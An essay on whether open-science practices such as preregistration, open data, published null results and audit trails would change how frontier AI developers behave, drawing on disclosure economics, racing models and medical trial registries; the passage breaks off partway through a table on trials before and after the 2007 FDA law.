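# Open-science norms as a safeguard for AI development: preregistration, open data, public audit trails and what they achieve

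## Open-science practices and the case for applying them to AI developers

Open science is a set of research practices that let other people check a scientist's work. Scientists state the plan of a study before running it, share the data and methods, and report every result, including the disappointing ones. Medicine, psychology and economics have all adopted some of these practices, largely because too many published findings failed when others tried to repeat them. Several groups of researchers now want to extend these open-science norms to companies that build AI, above all the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Those developers run many of the safety tests on their own models and write much of what the public reads about the results.

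Transparency can have a disciplining effect, in which developers change their conduct because they have to disclose it, or only an informing effect, in which outsiders learn more but the conduct stays the same. A company that has to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities might test earlier, fix a fault or delay a release because it knows the results will come out. Or it might do exactly what it would have done anyway and then publish a document about it. Informing outsiders is still useful, since a customer can go elsewhere and a legislature can pass a law. But people who propose openness as a safeguard usually hope for discipline, and evidence that outsiders learned something does not show that a developer behaved differently.

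### Merton's four norms

The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, inferred four norms from what scientists write about their work and what makes them indignant. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria set in advance, whoever makes it. "Communism" means that findings belong to the whole community. The discoverer keeps only the credit, and secrecy violates the norm. Scientists now prefer the term "communality" because of the political associations of "communism", according to *Merton’s norms and the Scientific Ethos*, a guide from BITSS, a transparency initiative in the social sciences. Disinterestedness governs conduct rather than motives. A scientist may want fame, but the institution punishes anyone who bends results to get it. Organised scepticism means withholding judgement until a claim has stood up to evidence and logic.

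Merton thought fraud was nearly absent from science because rival experts check results, not because scientists are virtuous. Scientists who know their work can and will be checked have little to gain by cheating. He called this "rigorous policing", which is a disciplining effect in the terms above.

Merton also saw that this policing would weaken in two situations. One is commercial technology, which is private property; he quoted an American court ruling that an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public altogether. The other is when the audience consists of laypeople, who often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one, so experts are more tempted to abuse their authority. A frontier AI developer is in both situations. It usually treats its training data and methods as trade secrets, and the people who rely on its safety claims include customers, journalists and officials as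 well as rival experts.

Merton's confidence about fraud now looks misplaced, but his explanation has held up better. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes two notorious cases of falsified data, one in political science and one in psychology. Other researchers were able to expose both because they had access to the original data. The article adds that nobody knows how common falsification is, because most studies do not release enough material for anyone to check.

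### The practices

Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, measures and analysis, made before anyone knows the results. It exists to stop people from searching data for a pattern and then presenting the same data as a test of it. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* gives it three features: the researcher specifies the design and analysis in advance, posts the plan publicly before seeing any outcomes, and then reports all the planned analyses. The third feature matters as much as the date, because a researcher who registers ten analyses and publishes only the best one tells readers very little. An AI developer could preregister a test of whether its new model helps novices make a pathogen by posting the questions, the number of participants and the score that would count as dangerous before the first participant starts.

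*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration, and that preregistration can even harm inference. That may well be right, but outsiders looking at a developer's safety test often have a more basic worry, that the company changed its danger threshold after seeing the score. A dated plan lets them check this, whether or not preregistration improves inference.

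A registered report also moves peer review to before the study. *Registered Reports*, a guide from the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes these reforms, defines the format by two conditions. Reviewers must assess the study before anyone observes its outcomes, and a plan that passes must receive an "in-principle acceptance". The journal cannot revoke this acceptance because of the results, though it can if the authors depart from the protocol or do the work badly. More than 300 journals have offered the format. Chris Chambers, who chairs the committee behind it, says that authors' incentives change "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one". Unlike Merton's mechanism, this one doesn't depend on anyone catching a cheat, because the journal has already agreed to publish and a flattering result brings no extra reward. A developer might submit a plan to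 compare two safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and a journal that accepted the plan would publish the comparison even if the company's own safeguard did worse.

Open data and code let an outsider rerun the work. For AI models, *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that people often confuse. Completeness is how much of the material behind a model the producer releases: training data, processing code, evaluation code, documentation, and the parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Openness is whether the licences let others inspect, modify and share it. A company can publish a model's final parameters and call the model "open source" without disclosing how it was made. White and colleagues use the established term "openwashing" for this. A narrower case is a developer's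 claim that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives this sample claim and lists what a reader would need to check it: the prompts, the scoring rules, the instructions for whoever judged the answers, and the exact version of the model.

Publishing null results means reporting experiments that found no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Its opposite is selective reporting, in which an author publishes only the favourable results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, blame selective reporting on journals that reject negative findings, the time it takes to write them up, the few citations they receive, and funders who prefer positive results. If a developer that published null results tried five ways of making a model more honest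 and four failed, it would describe all five in its system card, the report it publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards.

An audit trail is a dated record of decisions, versions and results that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, also want the record to be tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect later deletions or changes. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who had approved it, but this information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. System cards do not solve this problem because each describes a model at one moment, and neither does experiment-tracking software, which logs technical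 changes but usually omits who authorised them and why. An audit trail records approvals and waivers as separate entries. A frontier developer's trail might show that a model failed a security test on Monday, a named executive waived the requirement on Wednesday, and the developer released the model on Friday.

### Proposals to carry the practices over

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue for open-science practices on the grounds that policymakers cannot run the experiments themselves and so depend on published research. They describe the quality of that research as a signal-to-noise ratio, the number of papers with genuine, reproducible findings relative to the number whose findings are flukes. When the ratio is low, officials cannot tell which risks deserve attention, researchers keep disagreeing, and companies, which know their own systems best, can offer their own account instead.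 The likely result is regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The growing volume of papers makes this worse. Annual publications in information and computer science rose 72%, from about 476,000 in 2019 to about 819,000 in 2024, while those in biomedical and clinical research rose 26%.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their evidence from other fields. A project to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer-biology papers could repeat only 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than first reported. Of 100 psychology studies, 36% held up when repeated. In economics, they dwell on a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that growth falls once a country's debt passes certain levels. Governments cited it in favour of austerity, but other economists who rechecked the data found errors in the calculations and no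 common trend. The case shows how much influence an unchecked finding can have, although Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams probably make too much of it. They repeat the argument that the paper supported the eurozone's debt limit of 60% of GDP, but that figure had been in the Maastricht Treaty since 1992.

They propose three remedies: preregistration, larger samples, and the publication of negative results. Larger samples should be easier to get in AI than in medicine, because researchers can often repeat a run on a computer without recruiting another patient, and governments could supply the computing power. As a rough proxy for the ratio in AI, which they do not measure, they use a count of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that mention the code-sharing site GitHub. That count has been rising.

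The argument is also almost wholly about informing officials. Better research would help them regulate, and any change in a developer's conduct would come later, through the regulation. One of its own examples suggests that a rule achieves little by itself. An economics journal required its authors to archive their data, but a 2006 study found entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had them.

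Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, more important results must come with more evidence, but that the reverse holds for companies' claims about the safety of frontier models. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, yet when a company reports that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological weapons, it typically publishes a paragraph of prose, without the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. The researchers propose that NeurIPS require authors to list each safety claim and either release the supporting material or show it to a confidential panel. If authors could do neither, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but they could not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

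That penalizes secrecy without forcing anyone to publish something hazardous. It also leaves enforcement to reviewers, who can reject a paper. But a company can avoid conference review by putting the claim in a system card instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories want the legitimacy of peer review. This is true of some of the laboratories' work, but they have never needed a conference's approval to publish a safety report at launch.

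Navaie (2026) makes the fullest proposal in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a code of eight principles developed from Merton's norms. Navaie wants stricter norms for safety research than for other AI research because safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under attack and in rare conditions, whereas capability researchers show that it can do something. A good average score is weak evidence that a system will never fail in this way.

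| Principle | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Preregister hypotheses; release code, data, models and test procedures before publication, with documented exceptions for hazardous material |
| Comprehensive integrity | Report all results, including nulls; disclose funding and conflicts of interest; keep tamper-evident logs |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Make each claim only as strong as its measured support; preregister the analysis |
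| Reproducibility and adversarial verification | Supply everything needed for a repeat; commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim |
| FAIR stewardship (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable) | Maintain datasets, benchmarks and models as versioned, documented, citable objects |
| Institutionalised scepticism | Make attack by a "red team" of critics the default; publish their reports; reward people who find flaws |
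| Reflexive uncertainty accounting | Keep a running register of what remains unknown, and update it |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label conjecture as conjecture; appoint devil's advocates; invite audits from other disciplines |

The paper later rewords its eighth principle as "decision relevance", a duty to say what a result does and does not imply for someone who has to act on it. Researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple register of uncertainties. All eight principles apply to claims that justify a deployment, though a graded scheme allows dangerous or confidential details to be withheld.

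The code aims to make safety claims auditable, meaning that an outsider should be able to reconstruct a claim and contest it. It does not certify that any system is safe, which Navaie thinks no finite set of tests could do for a general-purpose model. Navaie also discusses box-ticking, where a practice is followed in form but not in substance. The code tries to counter this with random spot checks and a lottery that sends some claims to independent verifiers.

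The economics are harder to fix, because a company that pays for hostile replication is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Navaie therefore expects little from voluntary adoption and looks to conferences, funders and regulators to impose the cost on everyone. The code's only results so far come from a small survey of alignment papers and a trial of the scoring scheme. Navaie calls it a proposal and not a validated intervention, and describes the controlled comparison needed to test whether it works.

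### From disclosure to conduct

All these proposals produce documents. For a document to alter what a developer does, four things have to hold:

1. The disclosure is true and complete.
2. Someone reads it and understands it.
3. That reader can do something that matters to the developer.
4. The developer expects all this and adjusts its conduct beforehand.

Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, and a new model exceeds that level. A duty to publish will affect the launch only if the report contains the real score from a fair test. A regulator, a large customer or a journalist then has to notice that the score is too high, and be able to harm the company, for example with a fine, a cancelled contract or an embarrassing story. The company also has to expect that harm while it can still postpone the launch, and judge that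 it would be worse than the delay.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. If a company puts the chances of an honest report, of anybody noticing it, and of their acting on it at one half each, a penalty of $80 million affects its decision as much as a guaranteed penalty of $10 million. Because the company acts on its own estimate of these chances, a spot check can change conduct even in laboratories that no inspector visits. But a company that expects trouble from a bad result may run fewer tests or write a vaguer report instead of changing its conduct.

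Research on disclosure laws in other industries broadly supports the chain. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter on how such laws might develop, uses an "action cycle" that begins when users perceive and understand new information and ends, if all goes well, with the firm changing its conduct. The Transparency Policy Project, the Harvard group behind that work, holds that disclosure is effective only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the firms that supply it. It says the usual obstacles are limited human attention, firms that game the system, and users who have no real alternative. Ojewale and colleagues, writing from computer science, similarly argue that accountability needs identifiable people, a body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences, all of which records can support but not replace.

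### The main positions

People who want developers to publish as much as possible rely on large numbers of potential readers to scrutinise what is published. White and colleagues want producers to release everything that went into a model under open licences, so that anyone could test the producer's claims about it.

Others would have companies publish their commitments and report their risks to government, which has the power to act on the reports. The commitments usually appear in a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and disclosure laws for frontier developers have begun to follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)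 proposes first requiring companies to notify the government before a large training run. Later, companies might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually get permission.

A third camp doubts that anything a company writes about itself will be complete, and would give third-party assessors access to its models and internal records. Vishwarupe and colleagues lean this way for hazardous material. They want a qualified independent party to be able to examine the evidence, but don't think the public needs to see it.

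Sceptics regard most disclosure as symbolic. They can cite Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, who argues that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own frameworks (summarised in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They can also cite Fung, Graham and Weil, who studied eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended audience. Yet Fung and colleagues think such policies can improve markets and public debate, provided that the information is accurate and serves the needs of ordinary people, and that the rules stay ahead of firms looking for loopholes.

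## Theory: when disclosure should change conduct and when it should do harm

In the early 1980s two economists explained why a firm might publish unflattering facts about its own product without being legally required to. If their argument held for AI, a developer would gain nothing by hiding a bad safety result, and disclosure rules would be unnecessary. But the argument requires several assumptions. Theory can show which of them a conclusion depends on and roughly how much goes wrong when each one fails, but only evidence can show whether developers and their customers satisfy them.

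### The unravelling result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best to state the true number.

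Economists call this unravelling, because firms give up silence in order of quality, starting with the best. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever they think the quality is. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 50, so firms above 50 disclose. The remaining silent firms average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

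Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman who holds many pieces of data about a product. The proof can be put in terms of prices. Any seller can reveal everything, so no seller will accept less than the product is worth. Buyers who understand the sellers' strategy are right on average, so the average price equals the average worth. No seller can then get more than the true worth, because another would have to get less. Buyers assume that a seller withholds only what would hurt the sale, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

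Grossman shows that even a monopolist with no repeat customers should disclose, so the result doesn't depend on competition. This matters for AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models. But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result and point out that firms in many real markets don't disclose.

### When disclosure costs something

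Keep the same firms, but let disclosure cost 10. A firm of quality *q* that discloses now nets *q* − 10. Call the quality of the best silent firm *t*. Silent firms then range from 0 to *t*, so buyers pay *t*/2 for each of them. A firm exactly on the boundary must do equally well either way:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Firms with quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers value them all at 10. A firm of quality 15 would net only 5 after paying the disclosure cost of 10, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 10. The quality threshold for disclosure is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm discloses.

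Writing a report costs an AI developer very little compared with training a model. The greater deterrent is what the report reveals, such as methods that rivals can copy or facts that a plaintiff can use in court. One would therefore expect developers to volunteer benchmark scores and keep quiet about training data. Their silence about the data is then weaker evidence that something is wrong with it, because good developers also have a reason to be silent.

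Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, did not think this justified a law that makes everyone disclose. He found that firms already disclose more than is good for society, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales without disclosure. In the example, four-fifths of the firms spend 10 each to separate themselves from the rest, and no product improves as a result. Jovanovic warned that his conclusion seems to depend on special features of the model, in particular the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

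It also depends on quality being fixed, as does the basic unravelling result. Both describe the informing effect. Disclosure can have a disciplining effect only if firms are able to improve. Suppose any firm can raise its quality by 10 points at a cost of 6. If buyers can never observe quality, no firm will improve. If firms can disclose at a cost of 10, every firm above 12 improves and discloses. A firm at 12 would reach 22, spend 16 and keep 6, which is what buyers pay a silent firm when the silent firms range from 0 to 12. Firms below 12 stay silent and do not improve.

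So voluntary disclosure gives most firms a reason to improve, but not the worst ones, which a safety regulator would most want to reach. Compulsory disclosure would reach them, because when no firm can stay silent, an improvement earns any firm 10 and costs it 6, wherever it starts. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for a mandate, but it holds only if the disclosures are true and buyers notice them.

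### When buyers cannot check, or do not look

In Grossman's model, sellers make claims that anyone can verify afterwards. A doctor can state which medical school she attended, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is useless to a patient because nobody can settle what "best" means. "Our model is safe" is too vague to verify for the same reason, but outsiders who can run the model can check its refusal rate on a published set of prompts.

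Checking what a firm reports is still easier than checking that it has reported everything. Milgrom admits that his buyers must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves the case where they can't for later work. The outcome in the example depends heavily on this condition. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the firms have never tested their product and buyers can't tell which half. A firm with a bad result can then hide among the untested, so buyers can't treat silence as an admission, and every tested firm below about 41 keeps quiet.

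Preregistration is meant to address this problem. If a developer has publicly registered a test, outsiders know that a result exists, so silence again gives them a reason for suspicion, which they would not have if the test were unregistered.

Formal models also support the worry that a company may run fewer tests if it expects a bad result to cause trouble. Dranove and Jin cite models from 1985 and 1994 in which a firm that must disclose whatever it finds gathers less information, and they give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. The obvious remedy is to require companies to run the tests as well as publish the results, but then somebody has to decide what counts as an adequate test.

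Disclosure also depends on buyers' attention. Suppose disclosure again costs 10, but only half the buyers read disclosures or notice their absence, while the others pay the same price regardless. A disclosing firm then recovers its cost from half as many people, so the boundary rises from 20 to 40. If only a fifth of buyers are attentive, no firm discloses. If all buyers read what firms publish but naively assume that a silent firm is average, every firm below 50 can safely stay silent, even when disclosure is free. We cannot work out from this model how many of a developer's customers are attentive or naive.

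In Milgrom's model, when a salesman has many facts and the buyer can absorb only a few, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run 20 safety tests and readers can take in five. It publishes its five best scores, the lowest of which is 80. Sensible readers conclude that the other 15 scores are no higher than 80, so they are not deceived, but they learn very little about the tests that went badly.

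Dranove and Jin describe two more ways unravelling can fail, both of which could apply to a small industry. Two competing firms may both keep quiet because disclosure would increase price competition. A whole industry may also keep quiet because the information would put customers off every firm's product. In the cigarette industry, even the makers of less harmful brands did not want to discuss the long-term damage. AI companies might likewise keep quiet about a hazard common to all their models.

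An outside certifier could supply the missing verification, but theory predicts problems here too. Sellers who choose and pay their certifiers can shop around for a lenient one. They can also collect several ratings and publish only the best, which misleads the public even if every rating is honest. A certifier's concern for its reputation does not always keep it strict, because a garage that tests exhaust emissions, for example, may win customers by being known for easy passes.

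### Readers who can act

Fung, Graham and Weil's two conditions are that users build the information into their choices and that firms respond to those choices. Either condition can fail. A report is no use to a customer who has already signed the contract or who can't use it to compare suppliers. A firm will not respond if it never finds out why it lost a customer or if the lost business is too small to matter.

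AI safety fits these conditions unevenly. A bank choosing a chatbot cares whether the model leaks customers' data, and will pay for one that doesn't. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the people who would suffer are mostly not its customers or shareholders. Unravelling requires buyers who will pay something for every improvement in quality. Few buyers will pay to prevent harm to third parties, so disclosures about such harm need a reader who represents those third parties, usually a regulator.

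Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a more general criticism in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an essay on holding algorithms to account, where they argue that looking inside a system is different from understanding it, and that understanding it does not bring the power to change it. A company can publish so much material that the important part is hard to find. A system can also change after people have inspected it. Where nobody can act on what they see, exposure may produce only cynicism. The gap between seeing and understanding is especially wide in AI, because no one who downloads an open model's billions of parameters can tell from reading them what the model will do.

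One reply is that disclosure needn't be for everybody. Few investors read a company's full accounts, but the rest rely on analysts and auditors who do. A safety report could similarly be written for a few hundred specialists and a regulator that can impose fines. This answers the complaint about the public's understanding but not the one about power, because an expert who understands a report but has no authority over the company is in much the same position as a layperson who doesn't understand it.

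### Why scientists share, and whether firms would

Scientists publish even though they have no customers to punish them for silence. Merton attributed this to a norm, and there is some evidence that scientists hold it. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a forum post on whether AI companies would share their research, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists in which 91% agreed that one should share all relevant data. More recently, researchers have modelled whether scientists who cared only about credit would share anyway. The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first.

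The philosopher Michael Strevens treats sharing as a social contract. If two laboratories that might make the same discovery pool what they know, each becomes more likely to succeed eventually. On Strevens's assumptions, pooling does not change which would get there first if both were going to succeed, so both should be willing to agree to share. But each would do better still by reading the other's results and hiding its own, so the contract needs enforcement.

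*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) argues that scientists will often share without any contract. In its model, a project has several stages, and a scientist who finishes one can publish it for credit or keep it secret to get a head start on the next. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on two equally hard stages, each worth one unit of credit, and one of them finishes the first stage. If she publishes, she gets one unit and an even chance of the other, or 1.5 on average. If she keeps it secret, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, which earns her both units. Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage, and she has an even chance of earning the unit for the second. Secrecy averages 1.25 units, so she publishes.

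If the second stage is now worth ten units, publishing brings her 6 on average and secrecy brings her 8. In this example, secrecy brings her more credit whenever the second stage is worth more than twice the first. So Heesen's result holds only if credit is proportional to difficulty, or if early stages get more than a proportional share.

*Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that this condition fails in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental tasks, because most of the value would go to whoever completes the last step. It also gives two reasons to doubt Strevens's contract: shared information may speed up one company more than another, and companies whose leaders think they are ahead will not want to pool their results with those behind.

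Models that assume researchers work for credit fit commercial research poorly. US businesses spent an estimated $485 billion on research and development, nearly three-quarters of the national total, according to a 2022 report cited by the science magazine Nautilus. They do not fund this work in order to share the findings. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, regard commercial research as distinct from academic research and often inferior to it as a source of knowledge.

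Companies have their own reasons to publish some of their work. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish. A firm may also do open research to keep up with the state of the art, or give away software to sell services around it. When Bostrom wrote, most leading AI companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, but that is no longer true. None of these motives gives a company much reason to publish a test that its own model failed.

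A narrower pact looks more plausible. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* suggests that rival developers could agree to share everything relevant to safety, since this is unlikely to change who wins and every developer has some interest in the others avoiding a disaster. The weak point is safety research that also has commercial value. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and a better product. A company that found the next such technique would be tempted to keep it secret, so this pact would need enforcement too.

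### How knowing about rivals can raise risk

So far the worry has been that disclosure achieves too little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which information does harm. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
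- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the second team can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting it win. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, making its expected payoff just under 0.3 too, so it has no reason to try. But if the leader chose 0.8, the second team could overtake with a safety of almost 0.5 and expect a payoff of almost 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader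 win. The leader therefore can't raise its safety above its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. When the top two teams are close in capability, the leader takes hardly any precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. Strong teams expect to be well ahead and stay careful, and only weak ones gamble. If teams do not know even their own capability, all of them choose the same level of safety. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for two teams:

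| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and the paper's main conclusion is that danger increases as teams know more. However, no transparency policy involves a choice between publishing a company's capability and hiding it from the company itself. The relevant comparison is between private and public information, in the last two rows, where the effect is smaller and can go either way. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and skimping on safety matters more than skill.

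The information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is also about capability. Nobody reveals or verifies precautions, and the model includes no regulator, customer or treaty. They mention that teams could agree to stay out of a dangerous race, and that secrecy can weaken the trust such agreements need. An agreement on minimum precautions would achieve little unless each team could check that the others were keeping to it, so the model gives a reason to disclose precautions even though it makes publishing progress look dangerous.

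Bostrom's 2017 paper draws a similar division with a less formal argument. Openness about code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could narrow the gaps between competitors as they approach advanced AI. A developer with a small lead might then lose the race if it used any safety method that takes time or limits performance. But openness also spreads the benefits of existing technology and makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise them. Bostrom thinks the near-term effects are mostly good and the long-term effects are hard to judge. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both periods.

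### Attackers and defenders

Publication can also help people who want to misuse a technology. This kind of risk, which comes from true information, is called an information hazard. AI is unusually exposed to it because its researchers may publish the technology itself, not only a description of it. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based partly on 42 interviews with members of the field, observes that AI scientists build the things they study and then put them online so that others can check the work. A paper about a language model may come with the model, which a stranger can use the same day.

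Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, whether a good countermeasure exists, and how quickly people can adopt it. Many AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one cannot assume the same of AI. For example, developers cannot send a patch to people who read convincing propaganda written by a model.

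Whether disclosure does harm can change with time and with what other people know. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, releasing the more capable versions later because it was concerned about misuse. Shevlane's thesis describes how the plan depended on coordination with the rest of the field. Other researchers, including an undergraduate, worked on reproducing the model. Withholding a model no longer protects anyone once somebody else has published an equivalent. OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let people use it through an online interface, which allowed the company to set conditions on access.

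### Which kind of openness

These objections apply mainly to openness about models and methods: parameters, code, training techniques, and a company's progress. They are much weaker against openness about safety practice, such as which tests a developer runs, what score would stop a release, who can waive the rule, and whether anyone has done so. A company's waiver procedure is of little use to a rival trying to train a better model, and of even less use to a terrorist. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) highlighted the need to decide which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, a question on which safety researchers disagreed.

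Disclosing the results of dangerous-capability tests can both improve conduct and do harm. If a developer announces that its unreleased model has crossed a threshold for help with biological weapons, a regulator learns that stronger safeguards are due. But rivals also learn how far ahead the developer is, and would-be attackers learn which model to try to steal. Publishing the prompts that drew out the most dangerous answers would help attackers further. Confidential review of the kind Vishwarupe and colleagues propose would avoid some of this harm, and the developer could still publish the threshold, an outline of the test design and whether the model crossed the threshold. The public would then have to trust that competent reviewers had read the rest.

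## Medical and social research: what preregistration and results registries changed

In medicine, outsiders often did not know that a company had run a trial, so they could not treat its silence about the result as a bad sign. Among trials of drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis, 80–90% of those with negative or unclear results either never appeared in a journal or appeared in a form that suggested success, while nearly all the positive ones were published. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports these findings from earlier research.

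The US government opened a public trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals would consider a paper on a trial only if the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients. In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act, which requires the companies, universities and others responsible for drug and device trials to register most trials beyond the earliest stage and post the results.

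### Heart trials before and after the registry

A trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and weight. If researchers can choose which measure to emphasize after seeing the results, they have many chances to find an apparent effect by luck. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one measure, and a trial has ten unrelated measures. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A registry entry is supposed to prevent this by naming in advance the primary outcome, the one measure that decides whether the treatment worked.

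Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of such a change in 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

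None of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left a new treatment less room to show a benefit. The institute had become much more involved in designing the trials, and journals had adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations. For example, the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative instead of a placebo. But they say their design does not allow them to conclude that registration was the cause.

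Their tables suggest two more reasons for caution. First, ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, and only four of the later trials used a primary outcome of this kind. Lowering someone's blood pressure is generally easier than preventing a death. This can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the early trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes also succeeded, compared with one of the 21 later ones. Second, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so they may have registered before publication but almost certainly not before they were designed.

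The paper's best evidence for registration comes from the later trials. In 12 of the 25, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their headline measure afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This comparison does not depend on what else happened in 2000. It shows how much scope the researchers had to select a favourable outcome, but not how many earlier researchers had done so.

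### Before and after the 2007 law

Zou and colleagues used FDA reviews, a better standard for comparison than the researchers' own papers. The FDA reviews the trials behind each new drug and publishes its reviewers' conclusions, so an outsider can learn that a trial took place and what the FDA concluded, even if the company never published the trial. The team took all 142 efficacy trials behind the 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2014, searched for each trial in the registry and in medical journals, and checked whether the published conclusion matched the FDA's.

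| | Trials before the law | Trials after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Results in the registry | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Positive trials: unpublished or misleading | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
| Negative or unclear trials: unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Negative or unclear trials: published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

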